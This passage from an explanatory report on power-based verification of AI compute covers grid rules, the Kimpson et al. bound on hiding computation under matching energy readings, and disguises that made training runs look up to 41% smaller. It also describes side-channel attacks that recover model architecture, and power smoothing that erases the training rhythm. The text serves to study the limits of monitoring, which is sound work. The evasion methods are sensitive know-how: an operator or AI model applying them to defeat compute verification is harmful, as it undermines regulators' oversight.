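New grid rules may also change the signal at the meter. According to Mughees and colleagues, a May 2026 alert from the body that oversees grid reliability in North America named AI training and electric arc furnaces as the loads most likely to cause forced oscillations. The Texas grid operator has proposed that large loads should not repeatedly change by more than 10 megawatts within five seconds. A synchronised 100-megawatt run with a 30% drop would swing by 30 megawatts, three times that limit, so even operators who aren't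 trying to hide training may have to reduce the swings. *Designing Grid-Aware Dynamic Specifications for Large Data Center Loads* (2026) shows that simple smoothing weakens the cycle without changing its frequency. The tracker might still find the weaker line, but a realistic test would have to include the site's smoothing equipment.

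## How much hidden computation a power reading leaves room for

Because the energy an operation uses isn't fixed, an operator could run its declared work on unusually little energy and use the energy saved for work it didn't declare. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson et al.) calculates how much computation this could hide.

### The energy cost of an operation

A chip uses most of its energy when its transistors switch. The average energy per operation is

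*r* = *αCV*<sup>2</sup> / *N*,

where *C* is the electrical capacitance of the chip's logic, *α* the share of it that switches in each clock cycle, *V* the supply voltage and *N* the number of operations completed per cycle. Clock speed cancels out, since doubling it doubles both the power and the number of operations. It still matters indirectly, because a faster clock usually needs a higher voltage.

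Kimpson and colleagues measured the energy used per operation on an NVIDIA A100 by repeating a fixed-size matrix multiplication in 60 ways, combining five number formats, six kinds of data and two memory arrangements. The table shows how much each choice changed the energy per operation when the other two stayed the same.

| Operator's choice | Most expensive case ÷ cheapest |
|---|---|
| Number format | 13.5 |
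| Data values | 1.88 |
| Location of data in memory | 1.04 |
| Supply voltage | About 1.5 (assumed, not measured) |

Across all 60 combinations, energy use ranged from 0.786 picojoules, for multiplying zeros stored as 8-bit integers, to 19.5 picojoules, for 32-bit numbers chosen to flip as many bits as possible. Shorter numbers need less circuitry, and the chip can process more of them per cycle.

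Data values affect power draw because few transistors switch when successive numbers are alike. *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (2022) reports that an A100 drew 159 watts more multiplying random numbers than multiplying fixed ones. According to *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), this was a 67% increase, even though the GPU did about 4% fewer operations per second with random numbers.

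Memory had little effect on the A100 because a large matrix multiplication reuses each number many times, but it can matter more on other chips and for other work. Liu, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Joule is FLOP*, found that moving data took 17.9% of the energy of a large matrix multiplication on NVIDIA's newer B200. They wrote software that moved less data and, at the GPU's 1,000-watt limit, ran 5.2% faster than the best version in NVIDIA's library. A meter would have read about 1,000 watts for both. Kuruppu, Dangi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Impact of Physical Non-Idealities on Kernel Performance*, gained up to 3% on an H100 for the same reason.

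Assuming a fixed energy per operation gave errors of 5.9% on average and 25% at worst in tests by Liu and colleagues, even though they weren't trying to hide anything. Their own model had an average error of 0.7%, but it needs detailed counts of events inside the chip, which a power meter can't supply.

### Two runs with the same power trace

In the earlier model of a machine's power, *P* = *rF* + *P*<sub>0</sub>, hidden work splits the computing term, *rF*, into a declared part and a hidden part. It is then easy to construct two runs that look the same to a meter:

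| | Honest run | Run with hidden work |
|---|---|---|
| Declared work | 100 trillion operations/s at 2.0 pJ = 200 W | 100 trillion operations/s at 1.1 pJ = 110 W |
| Hidden work | None | 180 trillion operations/s at 0.5 pJ = 90 W |
| Overhead | 80 W | 80 W |
| Meter reading | 280 W | 280 W |

If both runs keep a steady pace, their traces are identical, but the second does almost three times as many operations.

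### Deriving the limit

Kimpson and colleagues assume that the meter is accurate and that the verifier can confirm by other means that the declared work ran in the declared number format. The verifier then knows the number of declared operations, but not how much energy each one used.

They define *β* as the largest amount of hidden computation that the reading can't exclude, divided by the number of operations the GPU could do in the same period at full speed in the declared format. Let *h* be the declared work divided by that same number of operations.

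Energy sets one limit. The verifier can object only if the total energy is more than the declared work could have needed at its highest plausible cost, *r*<sub>high</sub>, with the highest plausible overhead. The operator can hide the most by running the declared work at its lowest cost, *r*<sub>low</sub>, keeping the overhead low, and using the difference for hidden work at the lowest possible cost, *r*<sub>hidden</sub>. As a share of capacity, this allows

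[*h*(*r*<sub>high</sub> − *r*<sub>low</sub>) + Δ*P*<sub>0</sub>/*F*<sub>max</sub>] / *r*<sub>hidden</sub>,

where Δ*P*<sub>0</sub> is the uncertainty in the overhead and *F*<sub>max</sub> is the GPU's top speed in the declared format.

The other limit is time. The declared work occupies at least a share *h* of the period, which leaves 1 − *h* for hidden work. If the hidden work uses a format that runs *γ* times as fast, the limit is

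(1 − *h*)*γ*.

*β* is the smaller of the two limits. More declared work can hide more extra energy use but leaves less time for it, so the worst case for the verifier is the value of *h* at which the two limits are equal.

### The worst case on an A100

Kimpson and colleagues considered declared work in a 16-bit format, which an A100 can run at up to 312 trillion operations a second, and hidden work in 8-bit integers, which run twice as fast (*γ* = 2). The declared work used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules per operation.

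The overhead estimate comes from measurements of the GPU in different idle states. It drew 62.9 watts when cold, before any program had loaded, and 96.2 watts just after heavy work. Allowing another 5% at each end for sensor error makes the uncertainty in the overhead 41.2 watts.

To measure the energy used by hidden work, the researchers ran a fixed amount of declared work in a 10-second window and added increasing numbers of 8-bit multiplications of zeros. Each added operation used about 0.53 picojoules, and the researchers adopted 0.51, the lower end of the statistical uncertainty. Dividing the total energy by the number of operations would have given a higher figure, because the total includes energy the GPU draws even when idle.

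With these numbers, the energy limit is

(1.09*h* + 41.2/312) / 0.51 = 2.14*h* + 0.26,

and the time limit is 2(1 − *h*). They are equal when *h* is 0.42, which gives a *β* of 1.16. At 20% declared use, energy limits *β* to 0.69. At 70%, lack of time limits it to 0.60, and at 100% there is no time left to hide anything.

*β* can exceed 1 because it measures hidden work against the GPU's capacity in the slower, declared 16-bit format. In the worst case, the declared work takes 42% of the period. Hidden work running twice as fast in the remaining 58% could complete 1.16 times as many operations as the GPU could do at 16 bits in the whole period. If the hidden work also had to use 16 bits, it would need at least 0.76 picojoules per operation, and *β* would fall to 0.66. Kimpson and colleagues consider this restriction reasonable if the concern is secret training of a frontier model, because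 they don't think training in 8-bit integers is a viable way to build one.

The 1.16 figure relies on assumptions that favor the operator and may not hold in practice. The 0.51 picojoules comes from multiplying zeros, which computes nothing, so it is a very low estimate of the energy needed for useful hidden work. The lowest-energy declared work also used zeros. Random data used about as much energy as the most energy-intensive pattern, so an operator who needed real results from the declared work would probably save much less energy. The calculation also uses NVIDIA's published top speeds. With the speeds Kimpson and colleagues measured, *β* would be 0.91.

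In another respect, 1.16 may be too low. An operator can set the clock speed, but the computing centre that hosted the tests didn't allow this, and the clock stayed between 1,335 and 1,410 megahertz while the declared work was being measured. A wider range of clock speeds and voltages would probably widen the range of energy use. The readings also came from the A100's own energy counter, which is adequate for a laboratory test, but a verifier would use an outside meter.

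### A run that hid 0.41

The formula combines the lowest-energy declared work, the lowest overhead and the lowest-energy hidden work, and a real GPU may not be able to achieve all three at once. Kimpson and colleagues therefore tested how much work they could hide in practice. On another A100, they ran declared work on data that takes more energy to process, then left the GPU idle for the rest of a 10-second window. They compared this with a run that did the same number of declared operations on data that takes less energy and used the saved energy for hidden 8-bit work. The hidden work counted as undetected if the second run's energy was no more than three standard deviations above the average for honest runs.

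| Declared use of capacity | Hidden work achieved | Limit from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.19 | 0.47 |
| 15% | 0.29 | 0.58 |
| 21.6% | 0.41 | 0.72 |

Above about 24% declared use, the matched runs no longer fit in the window. The most computation an operator can hide is therefore at least 0.41 of capacity and, within the measured ranges, at most 1.16.

The experiment shows that matching energy readings can conceal a large difference in the number of operations. But the hidden operations used 0.54 picojoules each, about as much as multiplying zeros, so the experiment doesn't prove that an operator could hide that much useful work. At the 2.53 picojoules per operation that Kimpson and colleagues measured for part of a language model, the same energy would support only about 9% of capacity.

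### Narrowing the range with other checks

Kimpson and colleagues then calculated how far *β* would fall if the verifier knew more or could rule out some kinds of hidden work. Each row in the table also assumes the conditions in the rows above it.

| Added check or restriction | What it assumes | *β* |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the declared number format | Another method can show that the declared work ran in that format | 1.16 |
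| Rerun the declared work on the verifier's GPU | The verifier knows the operator's clock speed and memory use, and the two GPUs' costs differ by about 0.05 pJ per operation | 0.34 |
| Count only hidden work like that of a language model | Each hidden operation costs at least 2.53 pJ | 0.071 |
| Exclude the overhead of a cold GPU | The GPU is running, with its data in memory, for the whole period | 0.059 |

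Rerunning the declared work with its real data would show how much energy it should use. The energy use of three other A100s was within 2 to 3% of the first's, so a difference of 0.05 picojoules is plausible for GPUs of the same model. A difference of 0.2 picojoules, which might occur between GPUs from different makers, would raise *β* from 0.34 to 0.54.

Knowing the clock speed is a harder requirement to meet. If it is unknown, the operator could run the same work at a different voltage, and *β* would stay at about 1 even after the rerun. Kimpson and colleagues say that no method of checking the clock is ready for use. They suggest that an antenna beside the rack might detect the clock speed from the GPU's radio emissions. That would also reveal the voltage, because the relationship between the two is known for each GPU model.

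The restriction on hidden work makes the largest difference. Kimpson and colleagues took one layer of Pythia-6.9B, a language model, converted it to 8-bit numbers and ran it on real text. Each operation used 2.54 or 3.21 picojoules, depending on the arrangement, and they again took the lower end of the uncertainty range, 2.53 picojoules. Putting this energy figure into the formula without any of the later checks reduces *β* from 1.16 to about 0.40, so a verifier willing to accept this one assumption could do almost as well as one that reruns the work.

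But 2.53 picojoules isn't a minimum for all useful work. The most energy-intensive 16-bit matrix multiplication takes only 2.19 picojoules, which suggests that better software could reduce the energy the hidden work needs. Liu and colleagues cut the energy of an already well-optimised calculation by more than 5%, and an operator hiding a large run would have a strong incentive to look for bigger reductions.

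The last restriction raises the lowest possible overhead and narrows its uncertainty from 41.2 to 31.3 watts. Overhead still accounts for about 70% of the remaining *β* of 0.059. Kimpson and colleagues estimate that *β* would fall to 0.030 if trusted on-site equipment measured overhead directly.

Even a small *β* can matter at a large site. If the A100 results applied equally to each of 100,000 GPUs, there would be room for 10<sup>26</sup> hidden operations, the former US reporting threshold, in about 32 days at a *β* of 1.16, 90 days at 0.41 and 21 months at 0.059. These times are rough because Kimpson and colleagues haven't extended the formula to a whole facility. The operator could distribute declared work unevenly among the GPUs, and a meter on the building would add uncertainty about cooling and power losses.

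The formula also uses only total energy, not the times at which the GPU drew the power. A GPU can't change its power draw arbitrarily fast, and the operator may have declared a schedule, so the full trace could rule out some hidden work that the total can't.

### Estimating the size of a training run

A verifier might have an easier task if it already knows that a GPU is training a model and only has to estimate the size of the run. A research fellow at the University of Chicago Existential Risk Laboratory first tried this on a small single-board computer, in *Estimating LLM Training FLOPs on the Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*. The estimates for 21 simulated training workloads were off by 4.5% on average. Nobody tried to fool the estimator, and all the workloads used the same number format.

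The fellow then moved to two NVIDIA V100s, an older model of data-centre GPU, joined by a fast link. The new estimator subtracted estimates for memory traffic, traffic between the GPUs and other overhead from the energy used above idle, then divided the rest by a fixed energy per operation. The fellow ran 88 training workloads with different model shapes and batch sizes. Two-thirds of them were used to set the estimator's constants and the rest to test it, and this was done repeatedly.

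| Estimator | Median error on honest workloads |
|---|---|
| Power, memory and traffic between GPUs | 15.1% |
| Power alone | 12.9% |
| Small neural network using all three signals | 10.4% |

Adding memory and interconnect readings to the simple formula made it less accurate. However, the memory sensor recorded only how often the memory was active, not how much data it moved, so such readings may still be useful.

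The fellow then took the role of an operator trying to make runs look smaller, using only methods that would at most double the GPU-hours. The most effective method raised the median error to about 25%, and in the worst single case the estimate was 41% below the true number of operations. An error that large would let a run 1.7 times the legal limit appear to comply. The estimates were most vulnerable to unusually large batches. The neural network was the most accurate estimator on undisguised runs, but its estimates were the easiest to distort. Limiting the GPUs' power had little effect.

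Pausing the run made the monitoring program count it as four separate jobs, which would matter if the limit applied to each run. A verifier could fix this by adding up all the work on a GPU over a longer period.

The V100 errors are much smaller than a *β* of 1.16 might suggest, but the fellow tested a much narrower range of behaviour. Every workload was 16-bit training on random data and kept the GPUs busy, so energy per operation varied relatively little. None of the disguises changed the number format or the data values, or hid a second job beside the first. In the A100 run that hid work using 0.41 of capacity beside declared work using 0.216, a verifier who accepted the declaration would have missed about 65% of the operations.

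## What power does not reveal about a model and its purpose

A verifier that knew the exact size of a training run would still not know what the model was for. Suppose a company trains one model on chemistry textbooks and another on instructions for making chemical weapons. If the models have the same design, and the company uses the same batch size, software and GPUs, both runs multiply matrices of the same sizes in the same order, and only the numbers in the matrices differ. Developers usually cut training text into pieces of equal length, so the subject of the text doesn't change the amount of arithmetic in each step.

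The numbers a chip multiplies affect its power draw, but the large differences measured on the A100 came from extreme cases, such as multiplying only zeros. A model turns text on any subject into long lists of varied numbers, so changing the subject should affect power much less. This is an inference, since nobody seems to have published a comparison of two runs that differ only in their text.

However, power draw can depend on the content being processed. Greveler's group could recognise a film because a television's backlight changes with the picture, and text can also change the work a GPU does. In a mixture-of-experts model, for example, each token goes to only a few of many sub-networks, and the choice depends on the text. Gargiulo and Kulp cite studies that reconstructed users' text from these choices, and others that recovered a model's architecture and parameters from magnetic or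 electromagnetic emissions. These attacks reveal much more than rhythm and intensity. But a building's meter would blend the effects of these choices across thousands of requests, and even a verifier that had the parameters would need to test the model to learn what it could do.

### Recovering a model's structure

Power readings can reveal a model's architecture, meaning the number, type and size of its layers. *DeepTheft* (Gao, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) tests an attack by a cloud customer who shares a server with a company running an image-recognition network. The attacker can't see the company's programs, but can send the network a batch of images and read the energy counter in the server's main processor 1,000 times a second.

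The software first matched each reading to a type of layer, with 99.3% accuracy. The resulting sequence of layers was 99.75% accurate, counting missing, extra and wrong layers as errors. The software then worked out each layer's settings, with an average F1 score of 99.6%.

One setting, the number of filters in a layer, has too many possible values to learn from examples. The software instead estimated how much work the layer did and calculated the number of filters from

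operations = *C*<sub>in</sub> × *K*<sup>2</sup> × *C*<sub>out</sub> × *H* × *W* × *B*,

where *C*<sub>in</sub> is the number of input channels, *K* the width of each filter, *C*<sub>out</sub> the number of filters, *H* and *W* the height and width of the output, and *B* the number of images. With 64 input channels, 3-by-3 filters, a 56-by-56 output and 64 images, each filter needs about 116 million operations. An estimate of 14.5 billion operations would imply 125 filters, which the software would round to the nearest power of two, 128.

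Gao and colleagues tested their method on 1,152 architectures of up to 152 layers that were not in the training data. However, these came from the same families as the 10,000 architectures in the training data, and all the recordings came from one machine, which ran the networks on a CPU, not a GPU.

*Energon* (Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack tested on an NVIDIA A40 GPU. The attacker rents part of a GPU that someone else is also using and, without special permissions, reads its power and temperature seven times a second for two minutes. The targets were transformers, the type of network behind most language models. From these readings, a classifier identified the model's family 89% of the time on average for eight public language models, and 85% of the time for eight vision models. Running other jobs on the same GPU made little difference.

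In the model families examined further, the classifier always identified the correct number of layers or attention heads (the parallel units that compare tokens with one another). But each family had at most four models, all of which were in the classifier's training data, so the result does not show that it could work out an unfamiliar design. Nobody tried to disguise the models in either study.

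A verifier might use such methods to check whether a GPU is serving the model that its operator declared. But neither method recovers the training data, the developer's aims or the model's abilities. Chaudhuri and colleagues acknowledge that models with the same core structure may have been trained on different data. They also used the structure they had recovered to build a substitute for a translation model, and its translations were close to the original's. But the power readings supplied only the numbers of layers and attention heads, so the substitute's ability to translate must have come from its own training data.

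Fine-tuning a public model on harmful text normally does not change its layer structure, so both methods should produce the same result for the original and the fine-tuned version.

### When training is mostly inference

Reinforcement learning (RL) makes it hard to tell even whether a GPU is being used for training. In RL, a model generates answers to many problems, software scores them, and the developer updates the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The GPUs that generated the answers then load the new parameters and generate more. According to *Jet-RL* (2026), this generation stage typically uses vLLM or SGLang, two programs designed for inference.

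Writing the answers usually takes most of the time. The table shows how long it took in runs that developers or researchers timed themselves and did not try to disguise. *Seer* (Qin, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the timings for the first three models, on what it describes as production workloads. The timings for the maths and code models come from *History Rhymes* (2025), those for Qwen3-32B from *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), those for Qwen3-8B from *KV4-RL* (2026), and those for the video tasks from *RL in the Wild* (2025).

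| Model or task | Time writing answers | Time updating parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 87% | 10% |
| Moonlight | 84% | 14% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 63% | 31% |
| Maths model, answers up to 16,000 tokens | 91% | – |
| Code model, answers up to 16,000 tokens | 84% | – |
| Qwen3-32B, ordinary answers | 49% | – |
| Qwen3-32B, longer answers | 58% | – |
| Qwen3-8B, ordinary software | 54% | 29% |
| Qwen3-8B, faster writing | 37% | 40% |
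| Some video tasks | 30–40% | – |

Longer answers increase the share, which exceeded 95% in *History Rhymes* when answers could be 32,000 tokens or longer. Better software reduces it, as the two Qwen3-8B rows show. A verifier therefore has no fixed ratio to look for.

Each GPU's power trace also depends on how the developer divides the work. *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Sharma, Vegesna and Zhang, 2026) describes some runs in which writing and updating alternate on the same GPUs, and others in which each stage has its own GPUs. If the stages alternate in Kimi K2's proportions, about nine in ten short recordings would contain no updating. A rule that flags a GPU only when most of an hour's recordings look like training would miss such a run.

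When reinforcement learning (RL) uses separate GPUs to generate answers and to update the model, the GPUs generating answers never run the optimiser update, which Gargiulo and Kulp found to be the clearest sign of training. A perfect classifier would label those GPUs as running inference, though they are part of a training run. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded no RL, so their results don't show how well a current probe would recognise it.

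*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports measurements of this arrangement from the development of Olmo 3, a family of open models. The GPUs writing answers drew an estimated 600 watts each. Those updating the model drew only 130 to 220 watts, because they spent about 75% of the time waiting for answers. A verifier who assumed that the busiest GPUs were the ones updating the model would therefore be wrong. Morrison and colleagues describe the writing stage as "functionally identical to large-scale inference deployment".

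During RL, the GPUs that write answers keep receiving new parameters. In some of the runs that Sharma and colleagues studied, these GPUs paused mid-answer to load the new version. A public chatbot changes its model far less often, so regular pauses across a whole group of GPUs might suggest RL. But nobody seems to have tested whether a meter can detect these pauses, and other workloads can have regular rhythms too.

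Honest operators may also change the trace when they try to save energy. Sharma and colleagues lowered the clock speeds of the two stages separately, which reduced GPU energy per training token by up to 28% and speed by less than 2%. A verifier's earlier recordings of the same run might then no longer match the new trace.

Time is a misleading measure of how much of the computation is inference. Generation takes longer than training because the GPU often waits for memory, but training on a token takes about three times as much arithmetic as generating it. If each generated token goes into one update, and scoring is ignored, generation accounts for about a quarter of the operations, or more if the developer discards many answers.

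### Inference that produces training data

Developers also use models to write synthetic training data for other models. For Olmo 3, this took about 4.9 million GPU-hours on AMD chips in the Frontier supercomputer. The final training runs took 1.49 million GPU-hours on H100s at a site in Texas. The hours aren't comparable because the chips differ, but Morrison and colleagues' emissions estimates of 675 and 647 tonnes of carbon dioxide imply that data generation and final training each used about 2 gigawatt-hours.

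A meter at Frontier would have recorded inference while one in Texas recorded training, with nothing in either trace to connect them. A company might also save its chatbot's answers and decide months later to train a new model on them, in which case even the company didn't know the answers would become training data when its GPU generated them.

### Whether a rule can still separate training from inference

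If a cap on training ignored inference, it would leave out most of the time and energy of many RL runs, and all the computation used to make synthetic data. Other ways of telling training from inference may not help much. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* doubts that the number of chips in a job reliably indicates training, because a state controlling all the chips could break a large job into smaller ones. Traffic between chips in the same server may not help either, since training and inference both often spread a model over several chips.

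Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, is more optimistic about rules based on computation. Large training runs need a lot of power and equipment, governments can restrict access to advanced chips, and operations can be counted. The European Union's AI Act already presumes that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations has "high impact capabilities", which brings extra duties for its developer. Such a threshold can be useful without measuring danger directly, because it only has to select models for closer examination. But Ansari notes that the EU and US thresholds relied on developers' own figures, and that no regulator had an independent technical way to check them.

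Conventional training still used most of the energy for Olmo 3's final models. For the largest reasoning model, generating answers during reinforcement learning (RL) used only about 5% of the final run's energy, including the energy used to train its base model. Morrison and colleagues expect RL's share to grow, and the largest AI companies may already use much more RL.

The distinction between training and inference is therefore more useful in a legal definition than in power monitoring. A regulator could require developers to include the inference used to generate RL answers and synthetic data for a model in its training total, and an honest developer could report both. Power readings might put a rough upper bound on that total, but they couldn't show which inference belonged in it.

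### Declarations, samples and inspections

A declaration gives the verifier something specific to check. If an operator declares an RL run and says which GPUs write answers and when they load new parameters, a power trace could contradict that account but couldn't confirm it. As Kimpson and colleagues point out, a power meter can't establish that the declared work ran.

To check declared inference, Baker and colleagues suggest rerunning it on a random sample of prompts and comparing the results. If 1% of the records were false, a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one. The sample could also help show what the inference was for. Qin and colleagues say that RL typically produces 8 to 16 answers to each prompt, which would be unusual in a chatbot's records. But sampling can't reveal work that the operator left out of the records, so the verifier would still need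 some limit on hidden computation.

Training records are harder to check. Baker and colleagues warn that an operator could submit code that appears to train a model but overwrites its parameters with values prepared in advance. Some forgeries depend on arranging the training data in a particular order, which a verifier could prevent by requiring a random order. That doesn't work when the model generates its own data during the run, so RL is again harder to verify.

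Another option is to restrict what the chips can do. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a network that would let data pass from the chips holding a model's early layers to those holding its later ones, but not back, which would block the backward pass used in training. The network would probably require custom equipment, and the chips could still generate answers or synthetic data for a model being trained elsewhere.

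*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) proposes chips that sign certificates stating how long they ran and how large the job was. It treats the content of the training data and the completion of safety tests as separate matters that need more detailed verification. An inspector would need to examine the training text or test the finished model to find out whether the company in the first example was teaching its model to make chemical weapons.

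## Power smoothing and dummy loads in AI data centres

The power swings of a large training run can disturb the electricity grid and strain the site's own equipment. An operator with nothing to hide may therefore flatten them, which removes the training rhythm from its power trace.

### Why training swings worry grid operators

Electricity supply has to match demand from moment to moment, but power stations adjust slowly. *EasyRider*, which describes a Stanford design for smoothing the power of AI racks, gives 10 to 20 megawatts a minute as a typical rate for a fast gas turbine. A training site's load can change by more than that in under a second. *Privacy-Preserving Coordinated Operation of Power Grids and AI Data Centers* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites a measurement of a 50-megawatt block of a 200-megawatt training site by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC),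 which oversees grid reliability. The block's load changed at 1.9 times capacity per second for about a quarter of a second. If "capacity" means the block's own 50 megawatts, the load moved by about 24 megawatts in that time.

Repeated power swings can be worse than a single large one, because parts of the grid have natural frequencies at which the effects of small disturbances build up. Choukse, Warrier and colleagues at Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA analysed power readings from racks of H100s during a large training job and found most of the variation between 0.2 and 3 Hz (*Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*, 2025). Below 1 Hz, distant parts of a grid can swing against each other, and between about 1 and 2.5 Hz, neighbouring generators can do the same. From about 7 Hz upwards, the heavy sections of a turbine can twist against one another and weaken the shaft.

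Choukse and colleagues consider shaft damage a serious risk, but the shaft frequencies they list start above the range where they found most of the power variation. The slower oscillations are the more direct concern, although the abrupt power changes in each training cycle also contain weaker components at higher frequencies.

In January 2019, a fault at a power plant in Florida caused a slow oscillation that spread widely, with swings of about 200 megawatts that continued until operators disconnected the plant. Choukse and colleagues say the event caused no serious disruption. *EasyRider* appears to describe the same event, but attributes it to a load and reports damage to generators hundreds of miles away.

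In simulations of two North American grids, Ko and Zhu found that load swings could cause stronger oscillations when the swings were confined to a narrower band of frequencies. A steady rhythm is therefore harder on the grid, and it is also easier for a line tracker to follow. Choukse and colleagues ask AI developers to consider staggered schedules and less synchronised training, which would make the rhythm less regular even though concealment is not the aim.

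Smoothing the computation would not remove every oscillation. Mughees and colleagues describe a 14.7 Hz oscillation in northern Virginia that lasted nearly two hours and came from a single data-centre campus. They think the campus's power-conversion equipment was interacting with a weak part of the grid.

### Limits on how fast a load may change

Grid companies can limit how quickly a site's load rises or falls, how far it swings over short periods, and how much of its variation lies in a sensitive frequency band. Choukse and colleagues give 0.1 to 20 Hz as an example, but each utility sets its own limits. According to *EasyRider*, some new data-centre projects have already failed to get approval because of the instability that training could cause.

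On 4 May 2026, NERC issued a Level 3 alert on AI data centres and other large computing loads, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026). NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) explains that the organisation had seen large load drops and oscillations develop within seconds, leaving operators little or no time to respond.

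The NERC alert applies to grid companies, which pass requirements on to data centres. Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026) lists seven actions and says that recipients had until 3 August to answer 33 questions about them. One action is to collect technical data from computing sites, including how fast their load can change, and to write the data requirements into the conditions for connecting to the grid.

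E&E News' *AI boom sparks rare warning of ‘significant risks’ to grid* reports that NERC planned to write binding standards by the end of 2026, which could take effect in 2027 if the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves them. The more specific Texas proposal would limit repeated changes in power to 10 megawatts within five seconds.

### The cost of flattening a 100-megawatt run

Suppose a training run draws 100 megawatts for 0.65 seconds while it computes, then 70 megawatts for 0.35 seconds while its GPUs exchange results. This shape falls within the ranges in Ko and Zhu's model. The average is

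0.65 × 100 + 0.35 × 70 = 89.5 MW.

An ideal energy store could hold the meter at exactly that level. It would supply 10.5 megawatts during each high phase and absorb 19.5 megawatts during each low one. Either way, it moves

10.5 MW × 0.65 s = 19.5 MW × 0.35 s = 6.8 megajoules,

or about 1.9 kilowatt-hours. This is a small amount of energy, but the store must handle nearly 20 megawatts and repeat the cycle 86,400 times a day.

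The size of the battery depends on the power it must handle, not the energy. The battery in the *EasyRider* prototype would discharge fully in 25 minutes at its maximum rate. If it could charge just as fast, handling 19.5 megawatts would take about 8 megawatt-hours of such batteries, over 4,000 times the energy moved in one cycle.

These shallow cycles cause little wear. *EasyRider* estimates from an ageing model that its battery would last about 60 years on a measured H100 trace, or about ten years on a trace with deeper and more frequent swings. No one has run the battery long enough to test these estimates.

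The operator could instead run dummy work during the dips. Raising the low phase to 100 megawatts would add 30 megawatts for 35% of the time. This would increase average power by 10.5 megawatts, or 12%, and cost about $9.2 million a year at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour. An energy store that lost a tenth of the energy passing through it would waste about 0.7 megawatts, worth $0.6 million a year.

The energy store costs more to buy. Parts for the *EasyRider* prototype cost $0.35 per watt, which would come to $35 million for 100 megawatts. At that price, the electricity saved would cover the cost in about four years. This is a rough estimate, because the prototype handles only 10 kilowatts and has a larger battery than it needs.

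### Filling the dips with dummy work

Choukse and colleagues built a program called Firefly that checks each GPU's activity every millisecond. When activity drops, Firefly starts multiplying matrices on the same GPU, and it backs off when the training job needs the GPU again. It could raise power to the GPU's rated maximum and slowed training by less than 5%.

Running useful work instead of arbitrary multiplications would waste less electricity, but saving and restoring its state would delay the response. Firefly also uses many of the server's CPU cores, and a fault in the dummy program can crash the training job.

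NVIDIA has since built a similar function into its GB200 hardware. NVIDIA describes programmable limits on how fast power rises and falls, a minimum power level, and a timer that controls how long the GPU holds that level after its work stops. The cloud provider can set these limits without the customer's help.

Choukse and colleagues tested the GB200 feature on hardware, using an artificial load and a minimum of 65% of rated power. This minimum would have no effect in the 100-megawatt example if 100 megawatts is the GPUs' rated power, because the dips fall only to 70%. Choukse and colleagues also simulated a 90% minimum on their recorded training trace and found that it increased energy use by 10.5%.

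The minimum power level can't exceed 90% of the GPU's rated power, and the GPU may briefly go over its rated power by at least 10%. Power can therefore still vary by at least 20% of the rating, so power smoothing alone could not keep a 100-megawatt run within a 10-megawatt limit on variation. The feature also wears out with use, which a hardware counter tracks.

The newer GB300 adds capacitors to the rack's power supplies. According to *EasyRider*, they can smooth changes lasting up to 60 milliseconds. A 350-millisecond dip is too long for them, so the GPUs would still have to fill most of it with dummy work.

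### Batteries in the rack or at the site

Choukse and colleagues only simulated energy storage. They rated it against the other two remedies as follows:

| | Dummy work in software | GPU power smoothing | Storage in racks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Medium | High | High |
| Training performance | Medium | Medium | High |
| Extra energy | High | High | Low |
| Cost | Medium | Low | High |
| Ability to meet the strictest limits | High | Medium | High |
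| Reliance on the AI developer | High | Medium | Low |

They recommend combining storage with GPU smoothing, because storage sized for the training cycle is much too small for starts and stops. If the run in the example fell to 20 megawatts for a ten-second checkpoint, the storage would have to absorb about 70 megawatts to keep the metered power steady. It would take in 193 kilowatt-hours, about 100 times as much as in an ordinary cycle.

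*EasyRider* reports measurements from a working prototype that uses a filter made of coils and capacitors to handle the fastest power changes and a battery to handle slower ones. The battery responds through electronic circuits without waiting for software, which can take up to a second to detect a change. On training traces, the prototype kept changes in grid power below 10% of its rated power per second.

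The prototype used 19% less energy than dummy work in a test based on an old two-GPU server. Much of this difference came from a warm-up period that the dummy work needed, so the figure doesn't predict the saving over a long run.

A laboratory prototype doesn't show how well batteries would smooth power demand at a working AI site. Data centres already have backup batteries, and Mughees and colleagues suggest using them for the fastest changes and a central battery for longer ones. But *EasyRider* points out that conventional backup systems are not designed to smooth swings lasting several seconds.

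### What remains in the power trace

The *EasyRider* battery weakens fast cycles more than slow ones. From its control rule, the share of a cycle of frequency *f* that passes through to the grid is

1 / √(1 + (*f*/*f*<sub>b</sub>)<sup>2</sup>),

where *f*<sub>b</sub> is about 0.016 Hz at the prototype's settings. This leaves 1.6% of a once-a-second cycle and 16% of a ten-second cycle. In one training trace used to test the prototype, the largest dips came about 22 seconds apart. About a third of a cycle that slow would remain. The coils and capacitors further weaken anything faster than about 4 Hz.

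The table applies each remedy to the 100-megawatt example. It ignores losses and assumes that every rack behaves identically.

| Remedy | Average at the meter | Remaining swing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.5 MW | 30 MW |
| GPU power held above 90% | 96.5 MW | 10 MW |
| Dips filled completely | 100 MW | 0 |
| Battery with *EasyRider*'s settings | 89.5 MW | 0.7 MW |
| Ideal storage | 89.5 MW | 0 |

A site can comply with grid rules and still show a regular cycle in its power trace. The minimum GPU power level makes the swings smaller but doesn't change their frequency. Under *EasyRider*'s limit of 10% per second on changes in power, a 100-megawatt site could still swing by about 3 megawatts once a second.

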